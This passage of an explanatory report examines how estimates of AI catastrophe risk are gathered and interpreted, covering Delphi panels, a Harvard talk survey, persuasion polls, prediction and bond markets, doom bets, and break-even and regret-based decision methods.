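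Suppose that ten people would each put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5% before hearing any arguments. Each then learns two arguments for the danger and one against it, none of which the others have heard, and each argument raises or lowers the odds by a factor of 1.2. Before they talk to each other, each person gives about 6%. After they share their arguments, everyone knows 20 for the danger and 10 against it. The ten extra arguments for the danger multiply the original odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about six, so everyone gives about 25%.

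Nobody in this example has reasoned badly. If the 30 arguments are a fair sample of all the possible arguments, 25% is the better answer. But if the organizers invited only people who already worried about AI, the group has collected only one side's arguments. The same concern applies to scenario games. Five of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising took place at effective altruism conferences. In at least 25 of the 43, possibly including some of those five, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

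The anonymity of a Delphi panel removes much of the social pressure, but it doesn't help if the panel is one-sided, because the summary of arguments will be one-sided too.

### When a panel converges

Feedback between rounds of a Delphi panel can produce agreement without anyone having learned anything, yet reports often present growing agreement as a success. For example, the five people whose estimates, from 0.1% to 50%, illustrated the pooling rules would agree more closely if they saw that their median was 5% and each moved a third of the way towards it.

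| | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 5% | 13.2% |
| Second round | 1.7% | 2.3% | 5% | 8.3% | 35% | 5% | 10.5% |

The highest answer was 500 times the lowest in the first round and about 20 times the lowest in the second, and the mean fell by a fifth. The only new information between rounds was the group's own opinion.

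Defenders of the Delphi method expect the panellists who know least to change their estimates most, which would make the final answer better than the first. Researchers can check whether this happens on questions with known answers, but not for an AI catastrophe. Wright, Bolger and Rowe conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts' probabilities are often poor where there is little background data or feedback about outcomes. A Delphi panel gives experts feedback about what their colleagues believe, not about outcomes.

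The MIT AI Risk Initiative's study is a recent use of the Delphi method on AI. In any such study, comparing the first round with the last shows how much of the agreement arose during the process, because only the first-round answers are independent of one another. Seeing other people's figures doesn't always produce agreement, though. Participants in the 2022 tournament saw many such figures and hardly changed their own.

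*The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviews expert judgment, statistical forecasting, Delphi and prediction markets, and finds fundamental weaknesses in all of them for rare, high-impact events. It also finds problems with scenario planning, which doesn't try to forecast.

### An evening at Harvard

Most people hear about AI risk from a speaker or read about it, and never take part in a panel or workshop. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

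In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

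Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which are the midpoints of the two ranges. People's opinions changed less than that suggests. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The mean, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. When people can only choose between wide ranges, a few people switching ranges can move the median by 20 points.

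The less people had known about the subject, the more they moved. (One of the 89 had heard nothing about it before and is not in the table.)

| Familiarity before the event | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

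All four groups had started from similar estimates. The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others, which would also fit the lack of movement among the committed opponents in the 2023 project. Two people account for the fall among the experts. The familiarity ratings are also slightly unreliable, because people gave them after the talk, when some may have realized how much they hadn't known.

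Self-selection affected the level of the answers most. People who attend an evening talk about a book with that title are not typical, and their median before the talk was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave to nearly the same question in 2023. The assumption that companies proceed unimpeded probably also raised the answers, and the list of options may have too. The middle option of the seven was 40–60%, and the lowest was "under 5%", which covers both 4% and one in a billion.

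The change during the evening is less affected by this problem because it compares each person's two answers, but 40 people answered only the first survey. If all of them had kept their original estimates, the mean rise would have been about 4 points instead of 6. It would be smaller still if the talk had led some of them to lower their estimates.

Random changes of mind can't explain the result, because they would be equally likely to go either way, and a split of 29 to 6 or wider in favor of going up would then happen by chance only about once in 17,000 tries. But the survey had no control group, so it can't show whether the arguments mattered or whether the audience was responding to a confident speaker and to what he evidently hoped they would say. The speaker and his interviewer ran the survey themselves, though the answers were anonymous.

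The share who felt very or completely confident also rose, from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares rightly take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but a good talk for a false conclusion would also leave people more confident.

### Five hundred people and one argument each

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an experiment with a control that AI Impacts ran in 2024. It consisted of four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one argument, said how compelling it was, and estimated the probability again. The mean initial estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

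In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, often while saying they found the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts eventually noticed that each argument had come with a list of counterarguments. In the main poll, which left out those lists, the mean rose by about 1.3 points. Of the 500 respondents, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large between the two groups about once in 17 tries.

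As a control, AI Impacts presented a text as an argument for danger, though it only claimed that AI might contribute a lot to making music. This text was less effective than most of the real arguments at raising estimates, but more effective than two of them. Readers also rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Much of the change in estimates after a real argument may therefore come from people giving a slightly different answer the second time. People who answered with a slider changed their answers most often, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place.

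The argument that experts are worried was the least effective. One reader suggested that this was because the text gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimates, and many participants had started higher, so they had a reason to lower their own. If so, the 5% figure that campaigners cite to alarm the public might reassure many people.

The Harvard audience and the participants in the first poll differed in several ways that could matter. The Harvard audience had chosen to spend an hour listening to a well-known advocate, while the poll's participants had read a short text. The most revealing difference may be how objections were handled. At Harvard, Soares was there to answer each one, and most people who changed their answers raised them. In the poll, the objections came last and nobody replied to them, and most people who changed their answers lowered them.

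A reader of the AI Impacts results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument to see whether the estimates changed direction again. Researchers could randomly assign people to the argument alone, the argument with objections, or the argument with objections and replies. A fourth group could get the case against the danger first, followed by objections from the worried side. If the answers favored whichever side spoke last, the estimates would mostly reflect the order of the speakers. The researchers should also ask again a month later, since both studies measured the change almost immediately, and a newcomer whose estimate rises 12 points during a talk may lower it after reading a good reply.

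## Prediction markets when the event would prevent payment

Traders in a prediction market, unlike people who change their minds during a talk, can lose money if the argument that persuaded them is wrong, so they have a reason to look for the best counterargument before they act. Markets lose this advantage over other ways of asking for AI extinction, because extinction would prevent payment.

### From a price to a probability

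Kalshi is an American exchange where people bet real money on events. In 2025, rumors about President Trump's health pushed up the price of a bet that Vice President JD Vance would become president that year. Fortune reported that a $15 bet would pay $100, and treated this as a 15% chance. Traders who think the chance is higher buy the bet, which raises its price, while those who think it is lower pay $85 for the opposite bet, which lowers it.

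A prediction market's price can be read as a probability only if winners get paid, and soon enough to make the wait worthwhile. Suppose a "yes" share pays $1 if humanity dies out. The holder would be dead before collecting the dollar, and the share is worthless if humanity survives. Someone certain that AI will kill everyone therefore has no more reason to buy at one cent than someone certain that it won't, unless they hope to resell the share.

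In a prediction market on human extinction, a "no" share pays $1 if humanity survives. If humanity goes extinct, the share is worthless, but so is money left in a bank account. A trader who puts the probability of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 60% should therefore both buy "no" whenever it pays better than the bank. Their beliefs about extinction don't affect the choice, unless the more pessimistic trader would rather spend the money now.

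### Why nobody corrects a high price

Waiting also has a cost. If capital earns 4% a year elsewhere, a trader who is certain of "no" in ten years, and whose share earns no interest, should pay at most

1 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.68,

or 68 cents. A "yes" and a "no" share together cost $1, so a "yes" price anywhere up to 32 cents gives this trader nothing to gain by correcting it. For a market that closes in 2100, the "no" share is worth less than six cents today, and a "yes" price of 94% could stand. A trader might still profit sooner by reselling, but would then be betting on other traders' opinions. A platform that paid interest on the money it held would solve this problem, though a winning "yes" share would still be worthless.

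Contradictory prices can also persist because correcting them ties up money for years. On Manifold, which uses a play currency called mana, a market on extinction from any cause was once priced below a market on extinction caused by AI. Suppose the two "yes" prices were 4 and 7 cents. A trader could buy "yes" on any cause for 4 cents and "no" on AI for 93, paying 97 cents in total for a return of at least $1. But at 4% annual interest, 97 cents would grow to about $1.28 over seven years, so a trader who corrected the mistake and received $1 at the end would have earned less than by collecting interest.

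### When there are survivors

An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people who could collect any winnings. The difficulty is that the catastrophe could change what those winnings were worth. Survivors of a famine might need a dollar far more than they do now, or a dollar might buy nothing if the banks had closed.

Suppose a trader gives the catastrophe a probability p, and a dollar after it is worth m times as much to her as a dollar without it. Ignoring the cost of waiting, the highest price she should pay for "yes" is

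p × m / (p × m + 1 − p).

If p is 5%, this comes to 14 cents when m is 3 and about 1 cent when m is 0.2. Two people with the same belief could therefore trade at very different prices.

The platform also has to survive for traders to be paid. Manifold's market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires that many deaths within three months. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented there that in most such cases AI would kill everyone. Traders were therefore pricing only the case in which AI kills half a billion people and Manifold still pays out.

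### The figures

Metaculus, a forecasting site that awards points instead of money, has the most relevant questions, including lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (2024) and jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). The busiest related market on Manifold is Dillard's, on whether AI will wipe out humanity.

| Site | What has to happen | Date of figure | Participants | Answer |
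|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AI causes the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100 | October 2025 | 76 | 2% |
| Metaculus | Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | November 2025 | About 1,700 | 1% |
| Metaculus | The population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100, from any cause | November 2025 | 413 | 35% |
| Manifold | AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | June 2026 | 814 | 14% |
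| Manifold | AI kills more than 5% of humans in under three months, before 2030 | March 2025 | 7 | 5% |

The first two Metaculus answers are consistent only if a few thousand survivors of an AI disaster would have at least an even chance of lasting until 2100. The two questions attracted different forecasters, and rounding could explain some of the mismatch. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 27% chance that, if a global catastrophe occurs, AI would be the cause. If the 35% estimate refers to the same kind of catastrophe, multiplying it by 27% gives about 9%, close to the 10% that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave for rapid AI progress.

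Neither Kalshi nor Polymarket seems to offer a real-money market on mass deaths from AI. Asterisk (2026) found a few dozen AI markets on the two sites, with $25 million in trades, about which company will have the best model on a given date. The closest to a catastrophe market is Kalshi's market on the "Citrini scenario", which can pay out without any deaths. In this imagined economic collapse, AI causes high unemployment and a stock market crash. By March 2026, traders had bet more than $14 million on the market and put the chance of the scenario happening before July 2028 at over 30%.

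Exchanges may be unwilling to host markets on catastrophes. According to *Everything is gambling now*, a market on a nuclear detonation drew nearly $1 million in trades before Polymarket removed it within hours.

### Points instead of money

AI Impacts explains that Metaculus collects each forecaster's probability, combines the answers with a weighted formula, and scores forecasters on accuracy. Forecasters don't tie up money, so the cost of waiting doesn't distort their answers, and nobody gets more influence by staking more.

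The complaint about such sites is that forecasters lose nothing by answering low. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who answers p and survives receives a penalty of p². Someone who believes the probability is 20% can answer 0% and reduce that penalty to zero without risking a larger one, because the site will never score the answer if it turns out to be wrong. This scoring pushes answers down, while a market can leave a price far too high.

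Manifold's 14% is seven times Metaculus's 2%, a difference in the direction these incentives would produce. But the two sites have different users, the figures are eight months apart, and few people are likely to care much about points or mana due in 2100. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called such markets "mana-weighted polls", and the forum user scrooge mcduck also compares their prices to opinion polls. It seems best to read them as polls in which richer traders have more influence.

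### Tickets to a shelter

The economist Robin Hanson wanted traders to have an asset that keeps its value until just before a catastrophe. In his Overcoming Bias post *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a refuge in a mine with years of food and power. It houses forty expert hunter-gatherers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs, and opens every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket gives its holder one of the amateur places for a stated period. The organizers auction tickets years ahead, and people then trade them.

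Ticket prices also depend on factors such as interest rates and people's wealth. In *Compare Refuge, Resort* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson therefore proposes pairing each refuge with an ordinary resort and letting people exchange tickets to one for tickets to the other. General wealth affects both prices, so its effect on the exchange rate mostly cancels out, while fear of disaster raises only the value of the refuge tickets.

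Some tickets would be valid only if a particular event had just happened, such as a break in diplomatic relations between the US and Russia. A higher price for the resort ticket would mean traders thought the break more likely. If the price of the refuge ticket rose by more than that of the resort ticket, it would mean they also expected the break to lead to disaster.

Hanson accepts that somebody would have to subsidize the scheme. One reader objected that people in power would confiscate the tickets as soon as they became valuable. A worse problem for AI is that a ticket is valuable only in disasters that the refuge would survive, so an AI that hunted down survivors would make it worthless. Traders who became more afraid of that outcome would pay less for tickets.

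### Bets that pay the pessimist first

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan announced a simpler solution, which was to pay the pessimist in advance. He sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that doesn't share human values has ended the world before January 1, 2030. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017) gives the full terms, under which Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

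If Yudkowsky could invest the $100 at 2% a year above inflation, he would have about $129 by 2030. He would break even if his expected repayment were also $129, so that

200 × (1 − p) = 129,

which makes p about 35%. Accepting the bet therefore seems to show that he put the chance of doom by 2030 at 35% or more.

Yudkowsky's bet with Caplan doesn't reveal how likely he thinks doom is, because he wouldn't have to repay a bank after the end of the world either. Repaying double after 13 years means paying 5.5% a year above inflation. If a bank would lend to him for less, he should prefer the bank whether he puts doom at 1% or 99%. Caplan saw the bet mainly as one on real interest rates (rates after inflation) staying below 5.5%. Yudkowsky had another motive, which was to use Caplan's perfect betting record to help keep the world going.

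In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan reports that nobody else had tried to make the same bet until Greg Colbourn took $250 in exchange for $500 in 2030. With less than four years until repayment, the implied interest rate is at least 19% a year above inflation. Someone might accept such terms because of strong belief, poor access to loans or a wish for publicity, and the bet doesn't show which. The optimist also has to trust someone who expects to be dead by the repayment date. Collateral would help, but a pessimist who has to lock money away gains little from being paid early.

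### Markets on warning signs and on later opinions

Traders can collect on bets about smaller disasters. Manifold's market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* had eight traders in February 2026. Their prices implied a 36% chance that this would happen before 2050 and a 22% chance that it wouldn't happen this century. The rules exclude incidents in which an AI's operators knew the risks and ignored them, so an AI disaster that killed a million people might not count.

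Scrooge mcduck suggests using markets on smaller AI disasters to estimate the chance of larger ones. In many fields, the probability of a disaster falls with its size along a curve called a power law. Suppose traders gave a 10% chance that AI will kill at least a million people and a 5% chance that it will kill at least ten million. If every tenfold increase in deaths halves the probability, the chance of eight billion deaths is about 0.7%. If the second estimate were 4% instead of 5%, the same method would give 0.3%, so an error of one percentage point would more than halve the result. The curve also may not apply to AI, because a hostile AI, unlike a plague, might try to kill the survivors.

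*Bets on an Extreme Future* proposes betting on how people will bet later, when they know more. The 2022 tournament addressed the same problem with intersubjective scoring, which uses other people's present forecasts in place of the unobservable outcome. A market can also be settled by a later poll of experts. In one Manifold market, experts polled in 2100 will say what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction or worse before 2075. In September 2025, the market's 17 traders put the answer at 38%. But the poll can take place only if humanity survives, and knowing that it did may lead the experts to underestimate how great the danger was.

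### Conditional markets

In a conditional market, the organizers cancel all trades if a stated condition fails. Officials could in principle use such markets to compare the price of a bet on catastrophe with and without some policy. In May 2026, a Manifold market on whether AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 used several cruxes from the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees.

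| Condition | Chance if it happens | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an administrative disempowerment before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Developers shut down an AI for seeking power before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |

The overall chance must lie between the two figures in each row, so it is at least 13% according to the second row and at most 13% according to the third. It can therefore only be 13%, which would require traders to be certain that nobody will shut down a power-seeking AI and that revenue will keep doubling. Nobody corrected these prices, probably because the market had only two traders.

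More traders would remove such inconsistencies but wouldn't solve the payment problem, because near-extinction would still prevent payment. Conditional prices can also mislead officials. If governments would pause AI development only after a terrifying accident, catastrophe might look more likely with a pause than without one, even if pausing makes people safer. Asterisk adds that Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but the people who might use the answers haven't done so.

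### Reading beliefs from interest rates

Bond markets are far larger than any prediction market, and investors who lend for 30 years have to think about what will happen in that time. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that expectations about AI should affect real interest rates. People who expect to become rich or die soon have little reason to save, so lenders become scarce and rates rise.

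The forum post by Chow and colleagues that preceded the paper uses a standard formula:

r = ρ + σ × g.

Here r is the real interest rate and g is economic growth. The term ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including their chance of dying, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending even over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. An extinction risk of 1% a year would add about one percentage point to ρ, and so to the real interest rate.

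A two-point rise could therefore mean that investors expect growth of 4% instead of 2%, or that they see a 2% risk of extinction every year, which adds up to 45% over 30 years. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, show that some of this ambiguity would remain even if we knew the price of every asset. In their model, an extra dollar is worthless both after "doom" and after "bliss", when everyone already has all they want, so the two affect prices in the same way.

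Maresca (2025) adds another reason for high interest rates. Households may compete to build up wealth before transformative AI arrives, which could push rates up long before any breakthrough.

Chow and colleagues found that high real interest rates have tended to precede high growth in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. They found almost no direct evidence on extinction, so they had to rely on evidence about individuals. For example, people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Fear of extinction could raise rates, while fear of an AI catastrophe with survivors could lower them, because people would save to prepare for it.

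The 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, Halperin put it at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He thinks this shows investors aren't strongly confident that growth will soon reach 30%, and he attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to the fight against inflation.

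Interest rates are much less informative about moderate risks of extinction. The expert panel's forecast for rapid progress implies a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 0.2% until 2050. Even if every investor expected an extinction risk of that size, it would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the rate, too little to distinguish from everything else that affects bonds. If investors instead shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" within a decade, it would add at least one point. The rate rose by about that much between the end of 2022 and March 2026, for reasons that may have nothing to do with extinction.

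### What bonds did when new models came out

Looking at changes around AI news avoids some of this noise. The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell on average around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

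This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release either lowered investors' expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly chance they gave to doom or bliss by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to believe. If the effects add up, 30 releases lowered that yearly chance by almost three points, so it must have started at least that high, which implies a chance of at least about 59% over 30 years. Investors who thought doom or bliss that likely would hardly have accepted a 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

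Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download. Across 47 models, yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, which suggests that investors were reacting to something other than AI's abilities, such as who would profit. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forward the Metaculus date for general AI and those that pushed it back, whereas Andrews and Farboodi did find one in their later version.

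Other economists think falling yields are compatible with a boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a newer paper by Maresca, in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Yields on corporate bonds also fell around the releases in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. That is some evidence against Kung and Paron's explanation, since taxes don't back corporate debt, but it doesn't rule it out, because corporate yields usually follow government yields.

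## What a decision-maker can infer from conflicting estimates

An official deciding whether to fund a safety measure needs to know whether an AI catastrophe is likely enough to justify the measure's cost, not its exact probability. Conflicting estimates may still all fall on the same side of that threshold.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs C and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by a fraction r, from p to p × (1 − r). If the catastrophe would do damage worth L, the measure prevents an expected loss of r × p × L. This is more than the measure costs when

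p > C / (r × L).

If a $10 billion program of testing and emergency planning would remove 1% of the risk, and the loss is $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year, the break-even probability is $10 billion / (0.01 × $100 trillion), or 1%. The table shows how the break-even probability changes with r.

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability | Estimates above it | Estimates below it |
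|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | All those listed below, except the public's answer in odds | The public, answering in odds (1 in 30 million) |
| 1% | 1% | The 2026 expert panel (2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid), the public answering in percentages (2%), the 2022 tournament's AI experts (3%), AI researchers (5%), the concerned group of 2023 (20%) | The skeptics of 2023 (0.12%), the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%), the public answering in odds |
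| 0.1% | 10% | The concerned group | All the others, with the panel's 10% exactly at break-even |

The table uses one value of L for estimates of quite different events. If each life is valued at $1 million, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people costs $800 trillion, and the break-even probability for a measure that removes 1% of the risk falls from 1% to about 0.13%. For extinction it falls to about 0.013%, far below the skeptics' estimate. Discounting future losses raises the break-even probability. At 3% a year, a loss 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of its size, so the original 1% becomes 4.4%. Economists disagree about whether to discount lives at all.

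The value of a measure depends as much on the share of the risk it removes as on the risk itself, so a high P(doom) is not an argument for any particular measure. Researchers rarely ask for that share. Multiplying it by the risk gives the number of percentage points the measure takes off the risk, which in the example has to exceed C / L, or 0.01 points. Someone who puts the risk at 90% may think that no testing program could stop a superintelligence, and expect the program to remove only 0.005% of the risk. That is 0.0045 points, so they should reject the program. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and expects the program to remove 1% of it gets 0.02 points and should accept.

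A few studies come closer to what the official needs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asked its experts to judge each risk with and without cost-effective precautions. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 24 US-based experts on which laws and policies look most promising for reducing the probability of an AI catastrophe.

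### Whether 1% and 25% call for the same policy

One of the skeptics in the 2023 project thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high". Rosenberg and colleagues quote another who said that for the skeptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". The skeptics' median for that event was 1% and the other group's was 32%, so if the first skeptic is right, much of their dispute doesn't matter for policy.

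Two people who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 25% should both support any measure whose break-even probability is below 1%. If the $10 billion program removed 10% of the risk, for example, both should buy it. Their estimates can lead to different decisions about more expensive measures. Suppose a long pause in AI development would halve the risk but cost $5 trillion in lost output and delayed medicine. The break-even probability is then 10%, so the person at 25% should support the pause and the person at 1% should oppose it.

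The two would also choose different budgets. Suppose each $100 billion spent on safety halves the remaining risk. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, removing one percentage point of risk is worth $1 trillion. Someone who starts at 1% gains $500 billion from the first $100 billion, $250 billion from the second and $125 billion from the third, then stops because the fourth would bring only about $63 billion, less than it costs. Someone who starts at 25% stops after the seventh. The first person spends $300 billion and the second $700 billion, so a 25-fold difference in belief little more than doubles the budget.

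*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is severe enough. This is a good reason not to ignore a 1% risk, but it doesn't make a 1% chance equivalent to a 25% chance of the same number of deaths.

### Comparisons hold up better than levels

If an answer format multiplies everybody's estimates by the same factor, the ratios between the estimates stay right even though every estimate is wrong. Something close to this seems to happen. Slovic and Monahan's clinicians ranked the patients almost identically on both lists, and the ratio between the public's estimates for AI extinction and for all extinction hardly changed when the public switched from percentages to odds.

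An official can therefore put more trust in comparisons that the same people make in the same format. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Both figures may be too high, but a police force can still plan for losses to be about 50% higher if progress is rapid. Likewise, if the same panel members answered an identically worded question a year later and their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe had tripled, that would be worth knowing even if nobody trusted the original figure.

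Comparisons fail for very small probabilities, because people may write 1% whether the danger is one in a million or one in 200. An official also can't use ratios alone to decide whether to spend anything, because the break-even formula requires an absolute probability.

Cruxes show a decision-maker what to watch. The panel gives an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because the models were already out. But whether governments step in is close to the center of the disagreement between superforecasters and worried experts, so cases like this are more informative than another benchmark result.

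The evidence for any single level is much weaker. In *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, the forum writer Paal points out that the questions on which superforecasters earned their name could typically be checked within about 100 days. Encouragingly, the best forecasters in a later tournament run by Norway's defense research establishment scored about as well on questions that looked 521 days ahead on average. But an earlier study by Philip Tetlock found that experts did little better than random guessing on questions more than five years ahead, and 2100 is 74 years away.

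### What the review of methods found

Estimates calculated from data can disagree even more than people's opinions do. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Two teams had estimated the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance that a worker is infected by the chance that the infection spreads, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

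Every source on AI in the review relied on subjective opinion. Beard and colleagues informally rated ten methods, six of which are in the table.

| Method | Rigor | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of many opinions, averaged | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Average weighted by skill or track record | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
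| Delphi panels and similar procedures | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks (models of how events affect one another's probabilities) | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

None of the ten methods that Beard and colleagues reviewed did well on everything. They wanted researchers to make more use of structured procedures such as Delphi, especially for AI, where unstructured surveys dominated. The 2022 tournament was structured, expensive and long, yet at the end experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of eight. Better procedures have done more to document why people disagree than to narrow the range of estimates.

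Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that better analysis would take large investments, and that a probability means little unless the severity is stated. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigorous methods are harder to use but thought the field could easily improve on both counts. They seem right about the easy improvements, such as stating how sure one is. In their first article, they suggest that researchers leave this out mainly because admitting uncertainty makes them look less credible.

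### Averaging the estimates

The simplest response to a wide range of estimates is to pool them all and put the result into the break-even formula. Supporters can say that every decision implies a probability, even if no one writes it down. An official who turns down the $10 billion program is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Supporters can also cite Paal, who reports that in a forecasting competition run by a US intelligence agency, the best forecasts of Tetlock's team, which pooled many people's answers, were 35–72% more accurate than those of four rival teams. They can also point out that the Norwegian tournament took less than half a researcher's annual work.

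The main weakness of pooling is that it removes only errors people don't share. As Beard and colleagues explain, a crowd is wise when its members judge independently and each is a little more likely to be right than wrong. If they share a bias, the average keeps it, and adding people can make the group less accurate.

The result also depends on which estimates are averaged. The skeptics' 0.12%, the superforecasters' 0.38%, the tournament experts' 3%, the AI researchers' 5% and the concerned group's 20% have a mean of 5.7% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.8%. Both are above the 1% threshold, but adding the public's 1 in 30 million lowers the geometric mean to 0.2%. Because the groups gave estimates for different events, the average isn't the probability of any particular event.

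### Planning for the whole range

In robust decision-making, planners start with the possible measures rather than the probability, test each measure against the whole range of estimates, and look for one that does tolerably well throughout. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the think tank RAND, Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024) recommend testing measures this way and changing plans as evidence arrives. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a meeting at which members of Congress and security experts discussed "no-regrets" actions against AI risks, meaning steps worth taking whatever the true probability is. The UK's five AI scenarios have a similar purpose, and officials hope the whole government will use them as a common starting point, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*.

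In the next example, a testing program costs $10 billion and removes 5% of the risk, while a pause costs $5 trillion and removes half. Each figure is the policy's cost plus the remaining expected loss, in trillions of dollars.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If it is 3% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 3.00 | 20.00 |
| Testing program | 0.105 | 2.86 | 19.01 |
| Pause | 5.05 | 6.50 | 15.00 |

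Decision theorists define the *regret* of a policy as how much more it costs than the best policy would have. The testing program has a regret of only $5 billion if the risk is 0.1%, and none if the risk is 3%. Its regret is largest at 20%, where it costs $4 trillion more than a pause. The largest regret is $5 trillion for doing nothing and almost as much for the pause, so a planner who wants to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible picks the testing program.

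That choice depends on the highest estimate in the range. If it is 25% instead of 20%, the worst regret of the testing program rises to about $6.3 trillion, and the planner should choose the pause. The concerned group's median moved by the same amount, from 25% to 20%, during eight weeks in 2023. Under this rule, the planner relies on the most extreme estimate, even though robust planning is supposed to avoid reliance on any single one. She can avoid this by choosing only cheap measures that help at any probability. These are easy to agree on but may be far too weak if the danger is great.

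### Acting on what AI systems can do

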